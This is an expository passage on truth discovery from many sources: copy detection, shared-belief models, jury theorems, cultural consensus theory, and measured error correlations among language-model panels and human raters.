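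With that prior, the Latent Truth Model classified 99.5 percent of author claims correctly for 100 hand-checked books, against 88.0 percent for a majority vote. For films the figures were 89.2 and 82.1 percent. With a cut-off of one half, TruthFinder accepted every claim in both data sets, as expected from its formula. Voting made errors on books mainly because many shops list only the first author, so real co-authors did not get a majority. When the cut-off was lowered from 50 percent of the votes to about 20, voting did about as well on books as the Latent Truth Model, but finding that cut-off requires labelled examples.

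Both methods assume conditional independence and treat a source's reliability as constant across claims. Zhao and colleagues concede that IMDb might be accurate about horror films but not about dramas. They also tested the model on artificial data in which sources affirmed a growing share of false claims. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent until the sources' specificity (the probability of denying a false claim) fell below about 0.6, and was close to chance at 0.3.

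### Convergence and correctness

TruthFinder stops when its trust scores stop changing much, but this does not guarantee that they are near the truth. Gibbs sampling has a stronger guarantee, because if it runs for long enough, it gives the right probabilities for the assumed model and prior. The EM algorithm can settle on a bad solution if its starting values are poor, as it did with the nine language models.

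Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, remove EM's dependence on a good starting point. They divide the sources into three groups and average the reports within each group. They then compute a confusion matrix for each group from the pairwise and three-way statistics of these averages, using the same three-way structure that underlies the identifiability theorems. They use the group matrices to estimate each source's matrix, then run EM starting from those estimates. One round of EM achieves the best worst-case error rate possible for any method, up to a logarithmic factor.

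The guarantee requires that every possible answer is sometimes true, that the three group matrices are invertible, and that within each group the correct answer is on average more likely than any particular wrong one. Individual sources may be worse than chance. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with mostly spammers in which majority voting fails no matter how much data is collected, while the Dawid–Skene estimator's error falls exponentially. All these results assume that the sources' answers are conditionally independent given the truth.

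How many claims a method needs depends heavily on how much the sources overlap. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study yes/no claims, half of them true, where each source reports on a random share α of the claims. Let s be the geometric mean of the signal strengths of the second- and third-strongest sources, and let η be the error we will tolerate in the estimated strengths. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of claims needed to find the size of each strength grows as

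1/(α² s⁴ η²).

The α is squared because two sources can agree or disagree only on claims that both cover. If each source covers a tenth of the claims, a pair shares a hundredth of them, and the analyst needs a hundred times as many claims as with full coverage. Halving s multiplies the number of claims needed by sixteen.

Finding the signs of the strengths can also take many claims. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of sources and to 1/(α² s² b²), where b is the sum of all the signal strengths. The hard case is when two good sources are opposed by two equally inverted ones, and the only other evidence about which pair is good comes from many sources that are close to guessing. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can substantially reduce either data requirement, and that a version of the three-source formula, using the most informative pair for each source, essentially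 matches these limits.

The bookshops fall far short of full overlap. If they chose their books at random, two shops of average size would share an average of 0.6 books. A few shops are very large, but Dong and colleagues still found that only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of shops shared at least ten books.

### Copying

Web pages often violate conditional independence because one site takes its data from another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report that spread across many sites.

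Dong and colleagues detect copying from the errors that sources share. Suppose two independent sources each have an accuracy of 0.8, and there are 100 possible false values, all equally likely. The sources agree on the true value with probability 0.8² = 0.64. They agree on a false value with probability 100 × (0.2/100)² = 0.0004. If one source instead copies 80 percent of its values from the other, these probabilities rise to 0.768 and about 0.16.

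| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| Different values | 0.3596 | 0.072 | ÷ 5 |

One shared falsehood is therefore stronger evidence of copying than thirty shared truths. Once the algorithm has a probability of copying for each pair of sources, it discounts their votes. If three sources agree and each pair has a 0.4 probability of copying, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

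Using the table requires knowing which shared values are false, so the algorithm starts from a provisional estimate of the truth, uses it to find the copiers, discounts their votes and then revises the estimate. In a small example, five sources give the employers of five researchers. Two copy from a third, inaccurate source, and a majority vote gets three researchers wrong. In the first round, the algorithm gives a probability of 0.87 that the two independent sources are dependent, because they agree on three researchers. Once it has provisional answers, it finds that those three shared values are all true, and the probability drops to 0.18. The probabilities of dependence among the other three sources stay high, and the algorithm gets four researchers right. A fuller version, which also estimates each source's accuracy, gets all five right.

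Dong and colleagues prove that the simpler version always stops. The fuller version may oscillate between different answers, so they halt it when that happens. On the bookshop data, it chose the correct author list for 87 percent of 100 checked books, compared with 71 percent for a majority vote and 79 percent for a version that estimated accuracy but ignored copying. Adding similarity between lists raised the figure to 89 percent. (Voting scores lower here than in Zhao and colleagues' test because one missing or misplaced name makes the whole list wrong.)

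The circular estimation goes wrong when false copied values win the first round. The copiers then appear to share only true values, which is weak evidence of copying, and the independent sources that contradict them appear inaccurate. Dong and colleagues reduce this danger by allowing for dependence from the start, but do not remove it. In one simulation, ten independent sources were wrong 90 percent of the time and nine others copied one of them. The independent sources seldom agreed, so the copied values gained a slight lead and gradually became dominant.

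Colluding sources that are accurate about everything else can also make a system accept a falsehood. In another simulation with 25 ordinary sources, four colluding sources could overturn one true value when their leader was right about all other claims and the rest copied 80 percent of its values. Overturning five true values took more than 700 colluding sources, because the falsehoods they shared revealed the copying.

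The factor of 400 also depends on errors being spread over many possible values. If everyone who errs makes the same mistake, two independent sources share it with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and a shared falsehood raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 4.2. An algorithm that treats 100 errors as equally likely would misclassify a common misconception as copying. If every source stated the misconception, the algorithm would normally accept it as true and not count the agreement as evidence of copying.

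Sources can be dependent without copying each other. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2014), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, describe five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Three of them use similar extraction rules, so they find the same three correct facts and make the same two errors. These three correct facts are 50 percent of all the correct facts, whereas three independent programs of the same quality would have only 30 percent in common. A fourth program overlaps with these three less than an independent one would, because it reads the page's summary box while they read its text. In that case, a fact's absence from one program's output is little reason to doubt it. Pochampally and colleagues measure both kinds of dependence by joint precision (the share of a group's common output that is correct) and joint recall (the share of correct facts that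 every program in the group finds). These measures cover dependence that copy detection misses, but they too are defined in terms of which facts are correct.

### Stock prices and flight times

The most informative test on real websites is in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), by Li, Dong and colleagues. They used 2011 data on 1,000 stocks from 55 financial sites and on 1,200 flights from 38 travel sites. The sites disagreed on 70 percent of the items, although the researchers had expected clean data because errors could lose people money or make them miss flights. They ran each truth-discovery method twice, first having it estimate how far to trust each site and then giving it the sites' measured accuracy.

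| Method | Stocks, trust inferred | Stocks, accuracy supplied | Flights, trust inferred | Flights, accuracy supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | – | 86.4% | – |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 92.3% | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| Separate accuracy for each attribute | 93.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| Copy detection | 89.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

On flights, TruthFinder did worse than a simple vote when it inferred trust and far better when it did not have to. The voting rule was sound, but the inferred trust was wrong. Groups of flight sites shared data, including one group of four with an accuracy of only 53 percent. Their agreement made them look reliable and made the sites that contradicted them look unreliable. When Li, Dong and colleagues kept only one site from each known group, the accuracy of a plain majority vote rose from 86.4 to 92.7 percent. (The supplied accuracies flatter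 the methods a little, since they come from the same checked items that determine the scores.)

Copy detection was the best method on flights but did worse than voting on stocks. Many stock sites gave figures that differed slightly from the correct one. The detector treated these near misses as shared falsehoods, so it inferred copying between sites that were probably independent. Over a month of data, copy detection again did better than voting on flights (averaging 98.7 percent against 88.7) and worse on stocks (88.4 percent against 92.2).

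Adding more sources did not always help. When Li, Dong and colleagues added sites in order of quality and coverage, most methods performed best with the first five stock sites and the first nine flight sites, then got worse as more were added. Extra reports could only have helped if the sources had been independent and their accuracy known.

Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille compared twelve algorithms and likewise found that none was consistently the most accurate. An analyst therefore has to choose a method that suits her data. She needs some checked answers to see which one works, but these are usually scarce. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille note that the reference answers in such studies generally cover less than 10 percent of the data. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) reports experiments on artificial data in which sparse reference answers biased the comparison between methods.

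Reference answers can also be assertions themselves. Li, Dong and colleagues used the airlines' own websites as the reference for flights and a vote among five popular financial sites for stocks. An error shared by most of those five sites would have counted as the truth.

For twenty of the copy detector's mistakes on flights, knowing each site's exact accuracy would have corrected ten, and knowing which sites copied which would have corrected two more. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sites gave the same wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline.

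## What happens when all sources share the same error?

On those seven flights, most sites repeated the same wrong time. The problem is worse when all the sources, even the careful ones, rely on the same mistaken belief. Their agreements and disagreements then carry no information about whether that belief is correct. This can be proved in a few lines.

### The shared-belief model

Suppose that the truth can reach the reports by only one route. The truth value T influences the shared belief Z, which is what the sources as a body take to be true, and Z influences each report:

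T → Z → X_i.

Source i's report, X_i, matches Z with probability f_i, the source's fidelity, and is otherwise the opposite of Z. Once we know Z, neither the truth nor the other reports help to predict X_i. Z is wrong about a fraction ε of claims. For example, twenty encyclopaedias might all take a king's birth date from the same mistaken chronicle and differ only in their misprints. The misprints lower the encyclopaedias' fidelity, and the chronicle's error rate is ε.

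To find the probability of a pattern of reports, we add up over the possible truth values and shared beliefs:

Pr(x_1, …, x_M) = Σ_t Σ_z Pr(T = t) · Pr(Z = z | T = t) · Pr(x_1 | z) · … · Pr(x_M | z).

The truth value appears only in the first two factors, and adding their product up over t gives Pr(Z = z). Therefore

Pr(x_1, …, x_M) = Σ_z Pr(Z = z) · Pr(x_1 | z) · … · Pr(x_M | z),

and T has dropped out. Any two links between truth and belief that give the same distribution of Z also give the same distribution of reports, so the reports cannot favour one over the other. Another source only adds a factor that depends on z, and more claims are only more draws from the same distribution.

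The final formula is the Dawid–Skene model with Z in place of T. The theorems about three sources therefore still hold, but they identify each source's fidelity to Z. An analyst who wants to recover T will find nothing wrong when she checks how well the model fits, because the reports are conditionally independent given Z.

The label swap leaves two readings of the reports, but here there is a continuum. Suppose the sources collectively believe 30 percent of claims. Let d be the proportion of claims that are true, ε_1 the probability that the shared belief rejects a true claim, and ε_0 the probability that it accepts a false one. The reports impose one constraint on these three unknowns:

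d(1 − ε_1) + (1 − d)ε_0 = 0.3.

The shared belief could be perfectly accurate, with 30 percent of claims true. It could also be unrelated to the truth (ε_1 = 0.7 and ε_0 = 0.3), in which case d could take any value. Every claim could even be false, with the sources believing 30 percent of them.

### One shared error in ten

Take the three sources from the earlier example, but let 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 be their fidelities to Z instead of their accuracies. Half the claims are true, and Z is wrong about a tenth of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones. A source is right if it faithfully reports a correct belief or garbles a mistaken one, so

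p_i = f_i(1 − ε) + (1 − f_i)ε.

The true accuracies are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. The three-source formula uses only the rates at which the sources agree, which are the same 74, 66 and 62 percent as before, so it returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In terms of signal strength,

a_i = (1 − 2ε)(2f_i − 1),

so the shared error shrinks every source's strength by the same factor, here 0.8. The correlations between reports don't shrink at all.

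The probabilities for single claims are also too high. If Bayes' rule gives probability q that an answer matches Z, the answer is true with probability (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), which is 0.1 + 0.8q when ε = 0.1.

| Reports | Probability the analyst computes for the majority answer | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.988 | 0.891 |
| Source 3 dissents | 0.939 | 0.851 |
| Source 2 dissents | 0.840 | 0.772 |
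| Source 1 dissents | 0.509 | 0.507 |

Since q cannot exceed 1, no set of reports can raise the probability of truth above 1 − ε, which is 0.9. Suppose ten more sources, each with a fidelity of 0.8, join a unanimous verdict. The analyst's computed odds rise from 84:1 to about 88 million:1, but the real odds only rise from about 8:1 to 9:1, so the extra sources make the analyst more overconfident.

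### Numerical scores

The same problem arises when the reports are numbers, such as the scores that a panel of language models gives to a piece of writing. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, treats each judge's score as the sum of the true quality, a bias common to all the judges, and the judge's own noise. If these three parts are uncorrelated, the covariance of any two judges' scores is

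Var(truth) + Var(common bias).

If two judges' scores have a covariance of 10, true quality could contribute 9 and shared bias 1, or each could contribute 5. Adding a third judge gives two more covariances, but these don't separate quality from bias if each is the same sum of the two. Reference scores that contain the same bias to the same degree don't help either, because the bias is then included in the estimate of quality.

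*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can identify the error common to all judges from their scores without an external anchor or further assumptions about structure. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's error and a fixed offset. If we add to the true quality of each response any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, and subtract h from every judge's error, the common error changes by h. The scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them.

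One might hope that disagreement among the judges would at least serve as a warning. Let c be the common error and u each judge's own error. For J judges, Afrin and Shihab derive

variance of the error in the panel's average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Disagreement among the judges does not depend on c, their common bias. With four judges and Var(u) = 4, the expected disagreement is 3 whether c has a variance of 1 or 5, but the error in the panel's average has a variance of 2 in the first case and 6 in the second.

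Shared error matters more when someone selects for high scores. If a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the best average score, it tends to pick one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are Gaussian with no fixed offset, the judges overrate the winner among K responses by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the average score. With 32 responses, this limit is about 3.7 points when v is 2 and 6.4 points when v is 6.

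### Evidence, origin and incentive

Sources can share an error for at least three reasons, one of which is misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine a team of doctors who must decide whether a woman is pregnant, and whose test has given a rare false negative. Even if each doctor reads the result competently and without consulting the others, they will all be wrong.

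Sources can also share an error because they have a common origin, as with the encyclopaedias. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an opinion leader whom most people follow blindly, so the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

The sources may also share an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a trial in which every witness falsely claims that the defendant is innocent. These witnesses may know the truth. Z then stands for the story they have reason to tell rather than a belief, but the algebra is the same.

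An analyst who has only the reports cannot tell these cases apart, but each needs a different remedy. The doctors need another test, readers of the encyclopaedias need a record older than the chronicle, and the court needs a witness with nothing to gain.

The limit of 1 − ε applies only if all the voters' information about the truth comes through Z. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that in the usual models of opinion leaders, votes also depend directly on the truth. A large enough group then converges on the right answer, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. Suppose each voter repeats the leader's opinion with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges for herself, with an accuracy of 0.7. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the majority of a large group will almost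 certainly overrule him. If voters repeat his opinion with probability 0.4, their chance of being right when he is wrong falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the majority will almost certainly repeat his mistake.

### Juries that see the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the classic argument for trusting large groups. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and tends to 1.

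Dietrich and List object to Condorcet's assumption because jurors all see the same evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. She will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would give her no reason to expect this.

In Dietrich and List's model, votes are independent given the evidence, and each juror has a better than even chance of voting as an ideal reader of that evidence would. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority votes this way approaches one, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a larger jury is more likely to convict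 that person.

They also work out how confident a court can be after the vote. Let r be the probability of guilt before the trial, and let p(1) and p(0) be the probabilities that the evidence points the right way when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. After a unanimous guilty vote, the probability of guilt tends, as the jury grows, to

r·p(1) / [r·p(1) + (1 − r)(1 − p(0))].

With r = ½ and evidence that is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, this limit is 0.9. A court that requires a 0.95 probability of guilt could never convict, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously for guilt. The size of the majority also stops mattering in very large juries. If each juror has a 70 percent chance of reading the evidence correctly, a 70 percent majority for guilt leads to the same limit as a unanimous vote.

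Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this result to every common influence on the voters, including those unrelated to the question, such as the weather. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each voter is right with probability p > ½, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − p. Votes are independent given the problem and all its common influences. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the proportion of easy problems. It rises if most problems are easy, falls if most are hard, and stays at one half if the two are equally common.

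In the shared-belief model, a problem is easy when Z is right and hard when Z is wrong, so the limit is again 1 − ε. If p = 0.8 and nine in ten problems are easy, a single voter is right 74 percent of the time, a majority of three 82 percent and a majority of eleven 89 percent, and no group exceeds 90 percent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that easy problems should outnumber hard ones, because a voter who noticed that she was usually wrong could start reversing her opinions. But she can notice this only if she learns the right answers, which means she has an anchor. Without one, she has no reason to reverse her opinions, and hard problems could outnumber easy ones.

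Larger groups can also do worse than smaller ones when most problems are easy, if voters' accuracy on hard problems is not exactly one minus their accuracy on easy ones. Suppose 60 percent of problems are easy, and each voter gets 99 percent of the easy problems and 45 percent of the hard ones right. A single voter is then right on about 77 percent of all problems. The majority vote of a very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, or about 60 percent overall.

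The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* attributes the difficulty to a tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent. Votes are plausibly independent only if we hold every common influence fixed, including any misleading evidence. But if we hold misleading evidence fixed, voters are probably wrong more often than right. The entry's preferred theorem therefore allows each voter's chance of being right to vary with the circumstances, as long as it exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin. Larger groups are then more likely to be right, but only up to a limit that depends on how often the circumstances favour the truth.

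### What the reports still determine

Under the shared-belief model, the analyst can still rank the sources by accuracy. If all of them depend on the truth only through Z, and Z is right more often than not, the source that follows Z most closely is also the most accurate. The ratios of the signal strengths are identifiable too, because the unknown factor 1 − 2ε cancels. In the example where half the claims are true, the weighted vote is still the best way to choose answers, although the analyst's confidence in them is wrong. The vote still works because the more probable value of Z is also the more probable value of T.

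The ranking can fail if one source has its own access to the truth. Suppose a fourth source is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent of Z. It agrees with Z on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent of claims, so the analyst ranks it below source 1, which agrees with Z on 90 percent of claims but is right on only 82 percent. The four sources fit the Dawid–Skene model exactly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that the fourth one is different.

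An upper bound on ε makes the truth partially identified. If we assume that Z is wrong about at most a tenth of claims, source 1's accuracy is between 0.82 and 0.90, and a unanimous claim is true with a probability between 0.891 and 0.988. If the bound is a fifth, the lower limits fall to 0.74 and 0.793. If the sources collectively believe 30 percent of claims and the bound is a tenth, between 20 and 40 percent of claims are true. The bound has to come from outside the reports, and zero would be a poor guess. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language-model judges were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

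Logic can also reveal some shared errors, because some claims cannot both be true. The proof above does not use this, since it considers each claim separately. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two language models each accept both claims, we know without doing the arithmetic that both have accepted the same false claim. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which the two models accept the same false claim.

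In an illustration by Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. These contradictions show, without labels, that the models share an error in at least 6 percent of pairs. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept only the false claim, which can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the only upper limit on shared error available without labels is the rate at which the models accept a common claim, so two models that never contradict themselves could be wrong every time they agree. In their experiments, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors.

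### When the shared belief is the answer

For some questions, Z is what the investigator wants to know. If everyone in a village calls a plant by a certain name, that is its name there, and ε is zero by definition. An anthropologist who asks which illnesses a community considers contagious has her answer once she knows Z, even if the community is wrong about how those illnesses spread.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed cultural consensus theory for this purpose. An anthropologist often knows neither the right answers to her questions nor how much each informant knows. Their model assumes that one answer key, which they also call Z, applies to all informants, that informants answer independently given the key, and that all questions are equally difficult. Informant i knows an answer with probability D_i, his "cultural competence", and otherwise guesses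 among the L options. If M_ij is the proportion of questions on which informants i and j give the same answer, then

D_i D_j = (L · M_ij − 1)/(L − 1).

For true/false questions, the right-hand side is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, and D_i equals 2f_i − 1, so this is the product rule from the three-source example. Three informants are enough to solve for the competences, and Bayes' rule then gives the answer key.

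Romney and colleagues also give a way to check the assumption that all informants share one culture. If it holds, a factor analysis of the agreement table should find one dominant factor on which all informants score positively. Informants from two cultures with different answer keys would usually produce a second large factor. This check would not reveal a mistaken belief that everyone shares, because that belief is part of the answer key.

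"Competence" in this theory means closeness to the consensus. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to ten language models and to human respondents from ten countries in the World Values Survey. Some models scored higher than the human average on some topics. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a higher score shows closer agreement with the majority's answers, not better knowledge of the culture.

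Romney and colleagues tested the theory by giving 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true/false general-knowledge questions with known answers. They estimated each student's competence using only the agreement among the students' answers. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the real answers. They were also slightly higher on average (0.54 against 0.49). Some shared errors among the students would raise the estimates in this way, although chance could also explain a gap of that size.

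The inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions, with probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that Romney and colleagues called them uninteresting. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students thought the statement was true, so the method classified it as true. The data passed the single-culture check easily, with a first factor five times as large as the second.

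## How often do real sources make the same mistakes?

Researchers measure how common errors like the one about *Spartacus* are by giving many sources the same questions, marking the answers against a key, and counting how often sources get the same questions wrong. Most recent studies of this kind test language models, but there are a few figures for people.

### The effective number of votes

Let E_i be 1 if source i gets a claim wrong and 0 if it gets the claim right. The correlation between two sources' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Suppose there are k equally accurate sources, each error has variance v, and φ is the mean correlation across pairs. The proportion of sources that are wrong about a claim then has variance

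(v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent sources the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

which approaches 1/φ as k grows. If φ is 0.1, ten sources are worth 5.3 independent votes, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number is worth more than 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

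The formula fits the shared-belief model well. If the shared belief is wrong about a tenth of claims and each source has a fidelity of 0.8, the errors correlate at 0.17, so the ceiling is about six independent votes. A majority of five independent sources with the same accuracy (0.74) would be right 89 percent of the time, and a majority of seven 92 percent. The true limit for the dependent sources is 90 percent, between these two figures.

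Errors can also correlate without a shared false belief. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that repeated answers from one model correlate because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every source has a 95 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 55 percent chance of answering a hard one correctly, and half the questions are hard. The errors correlate at 0.21, which caps the effective number of votes at 4.7, yet the majority of a very large group would get every question right. The effective number therefore measures how redundant the sources are, but only roughly predicts the majority's accuracy.

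### Nine language models on one panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, applies the formula to nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

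The nine models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95 percent interval 2.07 to 2.31). Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and a panel of any size with the same mean correlation could not exceed 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. To estimate what independent models would have achieved, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them and computed each model's confusion matrix in each group. When he simulated the models' answers independently from those matrices, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. The simulation already allows every model to do worse on the pairs that divided people, so that kind of difficulty cannot explain most of the 22-point gap.

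All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, or about one in eleven. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about one in five thousand.

Rewording the prompt or reordering the possible answers made almost no difference. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.456 and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94. On two other data sets with a hundred human labels per item, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48, and the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

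Weighting the models by their inferred reliability did not close the gap either. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7 percent of the sentence pairs, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, and in the best of four data sets it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weights based on the models' measured accuracy reached only 72.2 percent. Inferred weights had done much better with Rozza and colleagues' nine small models, whose accuracies ranged from 24 to 75 percent. Kohli's models ranged only from 64 to 72 percent, so a weighted vote had little to gain by favoring the more accurate ones. Shared mistakes also distort the inferred weights, as they did for TruthFinder on the flight data.

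Weighting can help even when the effective number is low. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested seven models whose accuracies ranged from about 63 to 95 percent. Their errors correlated at 0.285, making them equivalent to 2.58 independent votes. The most popular answer was right 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the best model. Weighting the models raised their combined score to 96.2 percent, less than a point above the best model, but fitting the weights required questions with known answers.

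### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most of which had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected at random.

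More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both have average accuracy. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy adds 5.0 points, having the same developer adds 6.6, and sharing a base architecture adds another 7.6. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

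Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

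*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for wrong answers that tempt many models. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway, and counts only the agreement beyond that. It also measures how differently two models write by testing how well their responses compress together. When panels of five models were chosen to differ on this measure, their majority votes produced about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable panels. The correction suits comparisons between pairs, but it would hide a misconception shared by all 38 models, because it would treat the mistaken answer as a tempting one.

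Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different developers, with Anthropic's and Google's models the most alike at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models by training a simple classifier on each one's internal activations to judge claims true or false. With one type of classifier, the mean correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both classifiers accepted a false claim was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type, that rate was slightly higher across families. If p_1 and p_2 are the rates at which two sources accept false claims, they both accept one at the rate

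p_1 p_2 + φ√(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)).

Diversity can reduce the second term, but the first depends only on how often each source errs. Two sources that each accept 20 percent of false claims would accept the same 4 percent of them even if their errors were independent.

### When every source is wrong

Correlations between pairs of sources do not determine how often all the sources are wrong at once. Suppose three sources each err on half of all claims, and any two of them err independently. If either none or two of them err on each claim, they are never all wrong, and the majority is right on a quarter of the claims. If either one or three err on each claim, they are all wrong on a quarter of the claims, and the majority is right on the rest. In both cases φ is zero and the formula gives three effective votes.

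*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures joint failures directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The count also includes problems on which the models gave different wrong answers, so it is an upper limit on how often they all made the same mistake.

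Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because when dozens of models guess from a short list, one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Chen gave 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models, both with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and essentially none with them.

### People

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people by repeatedly drawing ten of the hundred human labels for each item. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. The table compares these results with the figures for models, including one from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) for numerical guesses.

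| Sources and task | Mean error correlation | Ceiling on effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Models, rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Models, competition mathematics (Chen) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Models, relations between sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Models, four-option questions (Nee and colleagues) | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Models, multiple-choice science (Chen) | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| People, Kohli's three data sets | 0.08–0.16 | 6–12 |

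The tasks differ too much for exact comparison, and Kohli's method favours people. Its answer key is the most common human answer, so the models can all be wrong about an item but people can't. The method also draws labels at random, which treats annotators as interchangeable and would hide any tendency of particular people to be wrong about the same items.

Studies of doctors suggest that human errors are only partly shared. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined diagnoses that physicians had made independently in online cases. Groups of two outperformed individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found that pooled mammography readings beat even the best radiologist, whereas Kohli's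 panel mostly failed to beat its best model. These improvements rule out completely shared errors, but they would also occur if the doctors shared some errors that no larger group could correct.

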